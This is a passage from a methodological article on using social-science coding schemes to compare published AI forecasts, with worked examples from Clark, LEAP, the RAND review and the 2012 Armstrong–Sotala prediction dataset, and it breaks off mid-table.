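# Structured Coding of AI Forecasts to Identify Neglected Variables and Drivers

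## What AI forecasts contain and what it means to code them

An AI forecast is a published statement that narrows what to expect of artificial intelligence. It may give a date, a probability, the output of a model, or a scenario describing what would follow if certain things happened. Governments, investors and AI companies use such forecasts to plan, but the forecasts differ widely, partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they use similar words for different events.

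Coding is a way to tell the two apart. The term comes from social science, not programming. A coder reads every text against the same written list of variables and records, by fixed rules, how the author treats each one. The list and its rules are called the coding scheme, or codebook. The results for a long essay and a one-line survey answer can then go in the same table.

### The kinds of forecast

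In an expert survey, many specialists answer the same questions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts of how AI will affect the US economy. Several of the researchers work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs a standing expert panel, LEAP.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool predictions from large numbers of volunteers. The Metaculus median for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. These dates come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues that the research organisation RAND published in April 2026. Sarma and colleagues caution that a platform has to tie its question to something a judge can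 check, which narrows what is being forecast and probably makes the predicted dates earlier.

Other forecasters build models around computing power, or "compute". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models the arrival of what it calls an Automated Coder. It estimates how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) such a system needs, basing the estimate on measurements by METR, which tests how long a task AI can finish unaided. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update shortened its timelines slightly further.

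Trend extrapolation omits most of this structure. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Sarma and colleagues extend this trend to forecast when AI agents could carry out week-long projects. Their two forecasts differ only in the assumed growth rate: the late 2020s at the 2019–2025 pace, and late 2026 or early 2027 at the faster recent pace.

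Scenario narratives describe whole futures, often with no indication of how likely each one is. A current example is *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the UK Government Office for Science wrote to help policymakers plan. The five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* are based on two key variables, one of which is whether AI-automated research drives rapid growth in capability.

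Some forecasts are statements by company leaders, which tend to be short and widely quoted. The example in the next part comes from a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

These kinds of forecast overlap. Kokotajlo, for example, reports a personal median alongside a model, and company leaders rely on extrapolated trends. Sarma and colleagues also treat the big technology firms' infrastructure spending as an implicit forecast. It may well be one, but a coder can't record a target, date or stated reason from a budget.

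### One forecast, coded

In the May 2026 newsletter *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) put a "likely chance (60%+)" on AI research and development without human involvement by the end of 2028. He explained the phrase as "an AI system powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". A coder who also reads the surrounding argument might fill in the following record.

| Field | Entry |
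|---|---|
| Target | AI research and development with no human involved: a system that could plausibly build its own successor |
| Test for whether it has happened | No explicit test |
| Date | By the end of 2028, and not in 2026 |
| Probability | 60% or more |
| Condition | "If scaling trends continue", attached to one step of the argument |
| Drivers | Programming skill; length of tasks AI can do alone; skill at research chores such as fine-tuning models; ability to manage other AI systems; capital |
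| Held fixed | Continued gains from scaling; continued investment |

Several of these entries took judgement. "Could plausibly" describes an ability, while "happens by the end of 2028" describes an event, and a company might have the ability for months before anyone used it. Clark also expects a proof of concept with a less advanced model "within a year or two", which needs its own record because it is a separate target with its own date. The condition is harder to code. Clark writes "if scaling trends continue" about models becoming creative enough to substitute for human researchers, and he argues elsewhere that AI may not need such creativity to automate its own development. Attaching the condition to the 60% would make the forecast look more conditional than Clark made it.

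The wording of Clark's forecast also changed within days. Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that it was "more likely than not" that, by the end of 2028, a person could ask an AI system to make a better version of itself and the system would do the whole job. The reporters summarised this as a 60%+ chance of a model "fully training its successor". A successor need not be better than the model that trained it, and training is only one part of research. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives the probability as "roughly 60 percent" and adds a 30 percent chance by 2027. Someone coding forecasts from press reports could therefore record three targets and three probabilities for Clark's one view.

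A variable is anything in a forecast that could take different values, such as the amount of training compute or the year of an event. The target is the event or quantity being forecast, together with the test for whether it has happened. A driver is a variable that the forecaster treats as a cause of the target. The same event or quantity can be the target of one forecast and a driver in another. For example, automated AI research is Clark's target, but the Centre for Future Generations treats it as a driver that leads to one set of futures if it takes off and another if it does not.

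For each variable in the scheme, the coder then records one of five coding states:

- *Absent*: the forecaster does not bring the variable up. Where Clark argues for his date, he writes nothing about regulation or electricity supply.
- *Mentioned*: the variable appears but does no work in the forecast. Clark notes that demand for AI outstrips the supply of compute, but only when he turns to the question of who will get access to AI afterwards.
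- *Held fixed*: the forecaster gives the variable one value and reasons from there, as Clark does with continued scaling.
- *Varied*: the forecaster considers more than one value and says what would change. Clark does this with creativity. He thinks uncreative systems could still push AI forward, only more slowly than systems with new ideas of their own.
- *Varied with numbers*: the forecaster also says how much would change. Clark puts no figure on "more slowly". Economists at the International Monetary Fund did so for another variable, regulation, in a 2025 forecast of Europe's productivity gains from AI. They estimated that rules which halved AI exposure in the affected work could cut the gains by over 30 percent.

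The hardest distinction to code is between "absent" and "held fixed". Anyone who extends a trend holds its causes fixed, usually without listing them. Sarma and colleagues are more open than most. They state that their analysis largely assumes continued investment, scaling and improvement, and that they do not develop the stagnation alternative in detail. A coder can therefore mark these factors "held fixed", but might have marked them "absent" if the paper had used the same reasoning without stating the assumption.

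### Why code a whole set

Coding many forecasts produces a coverage table, with forecasts in the rows, variables in the columns and coding states in the cells. Researchers can use the table to compare forecasts, find where they disagree and identify what they omit, all of which are hard to do by reading forecasts one at a time.

Comparing forecasts by date alone can mislead, because their targets may differ. Kokotajlo's date is mid-2028 and Clark's is the end of 2028. Kokotajlo's milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Clark's target includes research as well as engineering, and he says it is unclear how much of the research AI can automate. So Clark gives somewhat better odds, half a year later, to a target that looks harder, though "could plausibly" softens it. The choice of target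 can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour.

Economic forecasts are better material for studying disagreement, because the forecasters publish their inputs. The economist Tom Cunningham's draft *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Daron Acemoglu's 0.07 rests on a chain of estimates: AI can affect 20% of tasks, and firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, so AI changes 4.6% of all tasks. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same kind of formula but read the evidence on each component differently, and got a median of 0.68. They disagree with Acemoglu about input values, so new measurements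 could narrow the difference. The 30 comes from GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI in which investment in compute drives automation across the economy. No change to Acemoglu's 23% would make up the difference between his forecast and GATE's. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has also said that he does not himself predict 30% growth for the United States over the next ten years, so a coder has to record whether a number is a forecaster's belief or a model's output.

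Agreement between forecasts needs the same inspection. The International Monetary Fund and the Penn Wharton Budget Model both forecast small gains, and both use the 23% figure. The European Central Bank's forecast uses Acemoglu's framework. The Bank for International Settlements took its assumption of 1.5 points a year from two earlier forecasts in the same list. Reading Cunningham's notes on assumptions side by side shows how much these institutions borrowed. Someone who read the reports on separate days would think the institutions had reached their views independently.

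Omissions are the hardest to see in a single text, since every forecaster leaves out nearly everything. They are easier to see in a table that compares many forecasts. Cunningham marks a cell "(not discussed)" where a forecast doesn't cover a variable. Thirteen of the 14 forecasts don't discuss consumer surplus, the benefit that buyers get beyond what they pay. Eight don't discuss labour's share of income, and eight don't discuss compute.

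A neglected variable here is one that few forecasters vary although evidence from outside the forecasts suggests that it affects the target, so an empty column alone does not show that a variable is neglected. Consumer surplus does not qualify as a neglected driver of growth, because it is an outcome that the forecasters did not try to predict. Compute is a better candidate. Cunningham's cells also do not separate the coding states. The European Central Bank forecast uses the labour share in its method without predicting any change in it, while Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh derive a fall in wages of about 85%. Both cells count as discussed, but coding states would mark the first as "held fixed".

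### How far the field has got

No published study appears to have collected AI forecasts, coded them and then searched for what they leave out. The broadest recent synthesis, the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, covers surveys, platforms, compute models, trend extrapolation and scenarios. It sorts expert opinion into a few archetypes and traces the differences to three open questions, or cruxes. Sarma and colleagues state that it "is not a systematic review". They explain that most of the literature lies in blogs, discussion forums, prediction platforms and independently published analyses, outside the journals that academic indexes cover. They therefore used their own knowledge of the field to pick the main frameworks and broadened out from there. They write that a more systematic treatment "would be a valuable contribution".

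The researchers' method gives another reason to want a coded table. Language models drafted most of the prose, and the researchers checked and revised it. The recurring faults they caught included references to papers that did not exist and claims stated more confidently than in their sources. The researchers say they verified every citation. Even so, readers of a prose synthesis largely have to trust how it selected and weighed its sources, whereas a coded table can link each cell to a passage.

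For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues invited 32 experts to say what the field should work on, and 15 took part. The paper found no published objective overview of the field and recommended a full review of forecasting methods.

Earlier projects have done parts of this work. Some gathered many forecasts but recorded little about each, as in a 2012 database of AI predictions. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* describes a far larger collection by the commercial firm AIMultiple, whose analyst reviewed about 8,600 predictions to find out when experts expect AGI. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* sorts quotations by predicted year. Such lists can show that predicted dates have changed, but they do little to explain why.

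Reviewers who examined methods more closely covered fewer forecasts. Epoch AI compared timeline models and judgement-based forecasts by approach and by median. The medians ranged from 2043 for the forecasting group Samotsvety to beyond 2100 for a model that uses little specific information about AI. Convergence Analysis gathered notable predictions and found that many share assumptions about scaling.

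Related studies have developed coding schemes, but for other kinds of material. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses codes that its first author developed from interview transcripts, and the team used Claude to help classify the interviewees' positions. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) systematically reviews 59 papers that use scenario methods, and its coding describes the papers themselves. Three authors refined their definitions until they agreed on every variable. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) codes organisations' texts about AI, including whether a text depicts AI's development as inevitable or leaves room for human agency. This is close to coding whether the author holds the path of AI fixed or lets it vary.

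## Collecting published forecasts and reducing them to comparable entries

To create the rows of a coverage table, someone must decide which published statements to include and how to record "within thirty years" and "60% by the end of 2028" in the same fields. These seemingly clerical decisions shifted the results by years in the best-documented attempt for AI, a 2012 study of predicted dates, and a misread column produced one of the study's main findings.

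### The 2012 study

For the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the collection in *How We're Predicting AI*. Their definition of a prediction included conditional claims and claims that AI is impossible. They sorted the predictions by type, then focused on the 95 that gave a date for roughly human-level AI.

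Stuart Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 to a single year, which he called the median estimate for human-level AI. His rules were:

- For a range, take the midpoint, rounded down.
- For a year given with a 50% likelihood, take that year.
- For a collection of expert opinions, take the median expert's prediction.
- For someone who dated only partial AI or only superintelligence, take that date as it stands.

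The last rule is the loosest. Armstrong defended it by arguing that the list had few such predictions, with about as many below human level as above it. The errors may therefore cancel in an average, but each of those rows still records a date for something other than human-level AI.

Reducing each prediction to a single year let Armstrong and Sotala measure how far ahead people placed AI. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 they classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions had already failed, most made before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, and these showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figure weak evidence that experts favour dates in that range. They gave more weight to the similarity between the groups and to the disagreement among experts, whose dates were often fifty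 years apart. They concluded that experts added nothing visible to predictions of when AI would arrive.

They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the predictions did not fit the theory.

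### A misread column

Armstrong released the spreadsheet in two versions, one with his own dates and one without. In his post *AI timeline prediction data*, he asked readers to make their own estimates from the version without his dates, and to settle their criteria before they started. This is good practice for any coding project, and it also let someone find the study's worst mistake.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches when advanced AI might arrive, found that the spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert (Grace 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*). Eight columns recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. One of them, "expert authority", applied to 62 rows and appears to have meant that an expert gave a date without further justification, or that a non-expert relied on what experts thought. Experts who built a model or made an argument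 therefore ended up among the 33 "non-experts". Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others appear in both groups because they explained some of their predictions and not others.

Sotala (2016) confirmed the account in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. He had coded the data one way, and a misunderstanding about what the column meant then led to a false conclusion in the paper.

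The two counts are correct but mislabelled. Together they put 34 of 95 predictions (36%) in the 16-to-25-year window, and that figure doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. The comparison of experts with non-experts does, so it has to be dropped. For Grace's post, Armstrong ran a replacement comparison using AI Impacts' four groups of predictors and a wider window of 10 to 25 years. Researchers working specifically on AGI placed 54% of their predictions in that window, other AI researchers 27%, futurists 47% and everyone else 13%. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups still seem to differ.

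Sotala maintained that experts are still poor at predicting when AI will arrive, since they contradict each other and many past predictions have failed. That may be right, but the corrected groups give less support to the stronger claim that expertise makes no difference. A codebook is meant to prevent this kind of grouping mistake. It should treat who made a forecast and how they arrived at it as separate variables, and define each clearly enough that a second coder can apply the definition without asking the first.

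### Deciding what gets a row

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, published in 2015, is a second edition of the same collection, reduced from 95 entries to 65. The editors removed duplicate predictions from different sources, statements that did not seem to be about general AI, and some data that looked biased in ways they could not correct. They also removed survey medians, which had listed a whole group's opinion as one entry alongside the opinions of individuals. They added predictions that the first search had missed.

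AI Impacts also removed predictions that the same individual had made less than ten years apart. Without such a rule, Kurzweil's opinion would count once for every time he published it. But the rule suits a collection that goes back to the 1950s better than it suits current forecasts. It would reduce Kokotajlo's quarterly updates to a single date and discard his revisions, which are some of the best evidence of which developments change a forecaster's mind.

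It is safer to keep every dated statement and give each forecaster an identifier. An analyst can then use each person's latest entry to see the spread of current opinion, or all the entries to study revisions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a study of revisions. The institute asked its standing panel, LEAP, how large AI's impact would be by 2040, and asked again nine months later. On its scale, 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 for something like the rise of humans. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). Because each pair of averages covers the same people, the rise can't come from a change in who answered.

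Some forecasts stay in print after the forecaster has abandoned them. The 2012 analysis counted Armstrong's own 2007 prediction for the year 2207, although he no longer stood by it. Each entry therefore needs the date of the statement and a note if the forecaster has withdrawn it. Press reports can also produce several versions of one current forecast, as they did with Clark's. A coder can enter Clark's newsletter as the forecast and link the interviews and summaries to it, instead of entering each as a separate forecast.

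All this assumes that the search found the right statements. Armstrong and Sotala say only that Wang and Potter searched the literature systematically, so another team could repeat the coding but not the search. A comment under *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a collection of recent predictions on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a more typical procedure in unusual detail. The collector listed well-known people in the field, looked for a recent prediction from each, checked the results for gaps and repeated the process. The first results leaned heavily one way. The collector suspected that the starting list favoured people who expect AI soon, and looked for the views of the economist Robin Hanson to balance it.

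Adding Hanson probably made the collection more balanced, but it also made the collection's average depend on when the collector felt the balance was right. A written search rule avoids this by fixing in advance where to search, which search terms to use, what period to cover and what a statement must contain at minimum, such as an identifiable target and a date. The rule will miss some forecasts, but readers can work out which kinds.

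### Who chooses to publish

A search can't find forecasts that people keep to themselves. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to expect that early dates are published more often than late ones. People tend to state beliefs that they think others don't share. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years also has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has more reason to print the result.

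Collectors can add to the bias by recording predictions that AI will arrive by a certain date and omitting predictions that it will not. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The MIRI collection had an entry for Kurzweil's prediction but none for Kapor's. In another case, a group had apparently been asked to choose between AI within 70 years, AI much later and no AI ever. The collection recorded the "within 70 years" answers as predictions of 70 years and left out the rest. If the question had mentioned 40 years instead, the same procedure would have produced predictions of 40 years.

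A careful coder can fix those entries but cannot recover forecasts that were never written down. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others have no reason to.

To estimate the size of the effect, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, who answered because they were asked. In three of seven comparisons, the survey median was 7 to 23 years later than the median statement. In one it was two years earlier, and in the other three it fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts summarises the difference as roughly a decade, and elsewhere puts the bias at less than a decade. The evidence is thin because the groups match only loosely and one set of interviews appears in both the statement and survey data. A public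 statement may also name a later year than the one at which the speaker's probability reaches 50%, which would hide part of the gap.

Surveying researchers doesn't remove the separate bias that comes from career choice, since people who think AI is close are more likely to go into AI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates this effect at roughly decades, based partly on AGI researchers predicting much earlier dates than other AI researchers. In the re-edited collection, the median prediction since 2000 is 2033 for AGI researchers (13 predictions) and 2051 for other AI researchers (16 predictions). The same gap would appear if AGI researchers knew more, so the size of this bias is much less certain than its direction.

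Current forecasts show a similar split between people who volunteer them and people who are asked for them. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 announcement of its panel, compares statements by company leaders with the panel's answers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. In the spring of 2026, the panel's median expert put AGI at 2050, if it comes before 2100. That difference doesn't measure the bias from volunteering, because company leaders also have different information and incentives, and Amodei was not using the panel's definition. A coder can record whether each forecast was volunteered, given to an interviewer or elicited by a survey, so that an analyst can separate them later.

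### From a phrase to a year

Armstrong identified phrases such as "within thirty years" as hard to code, and read extracts of the papers to decide whether each meant a range or an end date. For a 2025 forecast that human-level AI will arrive "within thirty years", the coded date is 2040 under Armstrong's rule if the phrase means a range from 2025 to 2055, and 2055 if it means an end date.

AI Impacts used two fields instead of choosing a midpoint. The first is the earliest year by which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist, and the second is the latest year by which it implies that AI is less likely than not to exist. Either field can be left empty. The three readings give the following results for statements made in 2025.

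| Statement | Midpoint of a range | End date | AI Impacts' two fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Within thirty years" | 2040 | 2055 | More likely than not by 2055; second field empty |
| "In about thirty years" | Not a range | 2055 | Both fields 2055 |
| "During this century" | 2062 | 2100 | More likely than not by 2100; second field empty |
| "AI will not be here by 2055" | Not a range | No arrival date | First field empty; less likely than not by 2055 |

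As the last row shows, an advantage of using two fields is that they can record Kapor's side of the bet. They can also record Clark's forecast, with 60% by the end of 2028 entered as 2028 and 30% by 2027 entered as 2027. The weakness is that people often name a year well after the one at which their probability reaches 50%. For example, a prediction that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is entered in the first field as 3000.

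In this collection, the rule for reading a date from each prediction affected the median more than the choice of predictions. With Armstrong's dates, the median was 2030 both in the original set of 95 predictions and in the edited set of 65, which dropped some predictions and added others. AI Impacts' reading of the edited set gave medians of 2037 and 2033 for its two fields, up to seven years later than with Armstrong's dates.

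The midpoint rule may have contributed to the study's best-known result. If the phrases are read as ranges, the rule converts "within forty years" to 20 years ahead and "within fifty years" to 25. Both fall in the 16-to-25-year window where Armstrong and Sotala found their cluster, although neither speaker named a year in it. It would take a recount of the spreadsheet to find out how many of the 34 predictions are in the window because of the rule. A coder who stores the original phrase, the calculated year and the rule in separate fields can do that recount in minutes.

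### What one number leaves out

Forecasters today often give more than a date. A table of medians would show two forecasters in full agreement if both gave 2040, even if one was nearly certain of the 2030s or 2040s and the other would not be surprised by 2030 or 2100.

Copying only one number per expert can discard much of the variation in a set of forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three rounds of LEAP, which asked experts for a range of outcomes on many questions. Across those questions, differences between the experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in the forecasts. The other 49% came from each expert's own uncertainty, which a single number per expert would leave out.

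For the panel's 2026 forecast of AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, most LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen if it does happen, and the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A hurried coder could shorten this to "AGI: 2050", which omits the 80% probability, the range of dates and the fact that the dates are conditional.

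But 2050 is the halfway point only within the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives at all. Multiplying through gives the unconditional chances:

- By 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- By 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- By 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The panel's 50% year lies between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057 if the probability rises steadily between those years. This is an approximation because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, and an exact figure would require the individual answers. Still, comparing the panel's 2050 with another forecaster's 50% year would introduce a difference of several years that doesn't reflect any disagreement about AI.

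A fuller entry for the same forecast might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecaster | Median of the LEAP experts |
| Date of forecast | 20 April to 11 May 2026 |
| How it came about | Answer to a survey |
| Target | AGI, as the survey defines it |
| Test | More than half of LEAP panellists agree that it exists |
| Form of the answer | A probability, then years on the condition that it happens |
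| Values as given | 80% before 2100; then 2039, 2050 and 2065 for the quarter, half and three-quarter points |
| Values the coder calculated | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 |
| Exact wording | Copied from the questionnaire |

The form of the answer has its own field because it can affect the number. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes modest evidence that people forecast later arrival when asked for the probability of an event by a given year than when asked for the year at which it reaches a given probability. The last field is needed because the institute's summary defines AGI in two different ways, and only the questionnaire can show which definition the panellists saw. In the main text, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human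 labour. In a footnote, it must outperform the top human on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

### The LEAP question and its answer

An earlier LEAP question shows how much a reported forecast can differ from the one people gave. The first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer. Murphy and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the average expert saw "a 23% chance of the world most closely mirroring" that scenario, and a 28% chance for slow progress.

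The institute asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of progress. Each answer is therefore a forecast of a vote share, not a probability that the scenario will occur. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared it with an election forecast, where predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

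The blogger titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, worked through the difference with numbers. Take a panellist who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

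That is her best answer if the institute scores forecasts by squared error, as titotal says it does. If it scored them by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the likelier case. She doesn't write down 23% in either case. Nor can readers work out a panellist's beliefs from her answer, because a panellist who is sure that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will.

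By early December the institute had corrected the report. According to the new sentence, the average expert thinks that "23% of LEAP panelists will say the state of AI ..." the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change to its announcement.

The institute's researchers asked in this way so that they could score the forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that the panel's collective verdict deserves more trust than any single member's. He objected that the criticism applied to only one of 18 questions, and that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. These points are a reasonable defence of the survey, and titotal accepted that the other results stand.

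However, correcting the sentence could not fix answers from people who had misunderstood the question. The scenario descriptions filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question. An unknown share of the answers behind the 23% may therefore be ordinary probabilities. Titotal would have asked directly for the chance of each scenario and added a scoreable question about the panel's verdict. For the existing answers, a coder should enter "share of panellists choosing 'rapid'" as the target, leave the probability field empty and note that some respondents may have misread the question.

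The entry should also record the options panellists were given, because with only three, those whose view matched none of them had to pick the nearest. Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot, including AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Panellists who expected less had no lower option. A researcher on the project replied that some respondents had complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

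Any figure that respondents saw before answering also belongs in the entry. LEAP's experts forecast that generative AI would assist 18% of US work hours in 2030. They had read that the existing level was 2%, a figure from an early version of a paper whose later version implied about 4.1%. Their forecast is a ninefold rise from 2% but about a 4.4-fold rise from 4.1%, and nobody knows whether they would have given the same answer if they had seen the later figure.

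### How climate modellers share forecasts

Climate researchers avoid much of this work by having the forecasters fill in the entries themselves. For the sixth assessment by the IPCC, the UN climate panel, research teams submitted model results to a common database hosted by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). It holds 3,131 quantitative scenarios. According to *AR6 Scenario Explorer*, a page by the modellers' consortium (IAMC), these came from 188 modelling frameworks, and consortium members helped develop a common data template. Submission stayed open for 22 months. A scenario qualified if a peer-reviewed journal had accepted it by 11 October 2021, or if it appeared in a report that the IPCC had approved by then.

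Under the template, every team uses the same name for a given quantity. Researchers also vet the entries, checking among other things that a scenario's energy and emissions figures fit the historical record and that the team has supplied enough variables. Scenarios can stay in the database without passing every check. IPCC's *Data for Figure SPM.4*, which covers one figure in the summary for policymakers, specifies a vetted subset of scenarios and a variable with "Native-with-Infilled" in its name, which suggests that the variable combines reported values with estimates for missing ones. Where a team had reported values only every ten years, the analysts interpolated the years between.

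The entry rule would not transfer well to AI forecasts, because it would exclude most writing about AI timelines, including Clark's newsletter and Kokotajlo's updates. A template would not make the forecasts comparable either. Unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, which can mean the same thing to different climate teams, AGI often means different things to different forecasters, and a common column heading would hide this.

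The labelling of estimates is easier to adopt. When a coder converts a forecaster's "within thirty years" into 2040, the year is the coder's estimate, and the field name should identify it as one for anyone who later averages the column.

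## Choosing the variables and drivers to code

A coder can record a forecast's author, target and date without any theory of how AI develops, but choosing which drivers to code takes some theory. Many forces might affect when AGI arrives or what it does to the economy, and someone has to choose which get a column in the coverage table. The table can't show that a driver is neglected if the driver has no column.

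### Theory, texts or an existing framework

A *deductive* scheme comes from theory, and its designer writes it before reading the forecasts. A scheme based on Acemoglu's growth formula would have a column for each term, such as the share of tasks that firms will find profitable to automate. The coder looks for the same variables in every forecast and marks profitability "absent" if a forecaster never considers it. But the coder records nothing outside the theory. Acemoglu's formula has no term for investment in compute, so the table would omit the main driver of GATE, the largest forecast in Cunningham's list.

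An *inductive* scheme starts from the texts. The coder marks every force that an author names, then groups the marks into variables. This can reveal drivers that no theory predicted. *Why They Disagree* (2025) applies a related, algorithmic method to arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast. The researchers gathered the main optimistic and pessimistic arguments on three topics (existential risk, jobs and human relationships), found where they diverged, and identified the question underlying each debate. The disagreements were mostly about causes and predictions, so a scheme designed in advance around moral values would have missed most of them.

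But an inductive coder can't find a driver that every forecaster overlooks. The coder creates variables only for what the forecasts mention, so the table won't have even an empty column to show that the driver is missing. This is a serious fault in a search for neglected variables.

Forecasts that extrapolate a trend also tend not to mention its causes. Armstrong and Sotala suggest finding some of them with what they call a counterfactual resiliency check, in which the analyst imagines that history had gone slightly differently in some respect the model ignores, and considers whether the model would still have held. They judged that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, depends mainly on a continuing market economy and the absence of major catastrophes, both of which are candidates for a column.

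The remaining approach is to code the texts with a published framework and extend it wherever the texts don't fit. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) used a version called "best fit" framework synthesis. This approach is faster than grouping hundreds of marks from scratch, and it keeps questions that the original designer thought of even when few of the new texts raise them. But when a text only partly fits, a coder will tend to force it into an existing category and miss that the framework needs to change.

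For AI forecasts, extending an existing framework is probably the best of these options, provided that the framework comes from outside the forecasts. A framework built from the same forecasts would repeat their omissions.

### What the available schemes can record

Armstrong and Sotala's own scheme covers the form of a prediction and the grounds for it. They sort predictions into four types:

- *Timelines and outcome predictions* give a date for a milestone.
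- *Scenarios* set out what follows if certain conditions hold, such as mass unemployment if human-level AI is easy to copy and cheap to run.
- *Plans* claim that a course of action will work, for example that scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer would produce an AI.
- *Issues and metastatements* take in problems with particular approaches and claims about the whole field, including arguments that AI is impossible.

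They also list six methods of arriving at a prediction. A causal model derives a result from facts, so different facts would give a different result. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it. Someone who takes the "outside view" collects similar cases and argues that AI will follow the same pattern. The other three are philosophical argument, expert authority and non-expert authority.

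Many forecasters combine methods. Armstrong and Sotala find four in Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Time and Chaos": a causal model, a trend (Moore's law) used as one input, an outside view that groups computing with biological evolution, and heavy reliance on Kurzweil's own expertise. Each method therefore needs its own yes-or-no field, because a single field would force the coder to choose among four correct answers.

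None of these fields records a driver. If one forecaster builds a causal model around chip prices and another builds one around scientific breakthroughs, the two get identical codes. Later in the same paper, Armstrong and Sotala make a distinction that would separate them, between forecasts in which AI arrives through "grind", meaning hard work and money, and forecasts in which it needs new insights. They argue that people are fairly good at predicting grind and poor at predicting insight, and that forecasters who reason from computing power to AI often fail to show that no insight is needed.

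The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues puts a modern version of that distinction first among its three cruxes:

- *Capability*: will more compute and data be enough to take existing deep-learning systems to AGI, or does AGI require new approaches?
- *Diffusion*: once AGI-level capabilities exist, how quickly will they transform the economy and society?
- *Takeoff*: once AI reaches human level on key cognitive tasks, how quickly will it improve further?

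Sarma and colleagues then describe four typical positions by their answers to the cruxes. The table below rearranges their summary to give each crux its own column.

| Position | Capability | Diffusion | Takeoff | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Current architecture is enough, with incremental improvements | Probably rapid | AI-driven research shortens it | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
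| Paradigm shift advocate, nearer end | Scaling continues, but needs targeted innovations | Uncertain | Gradual | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
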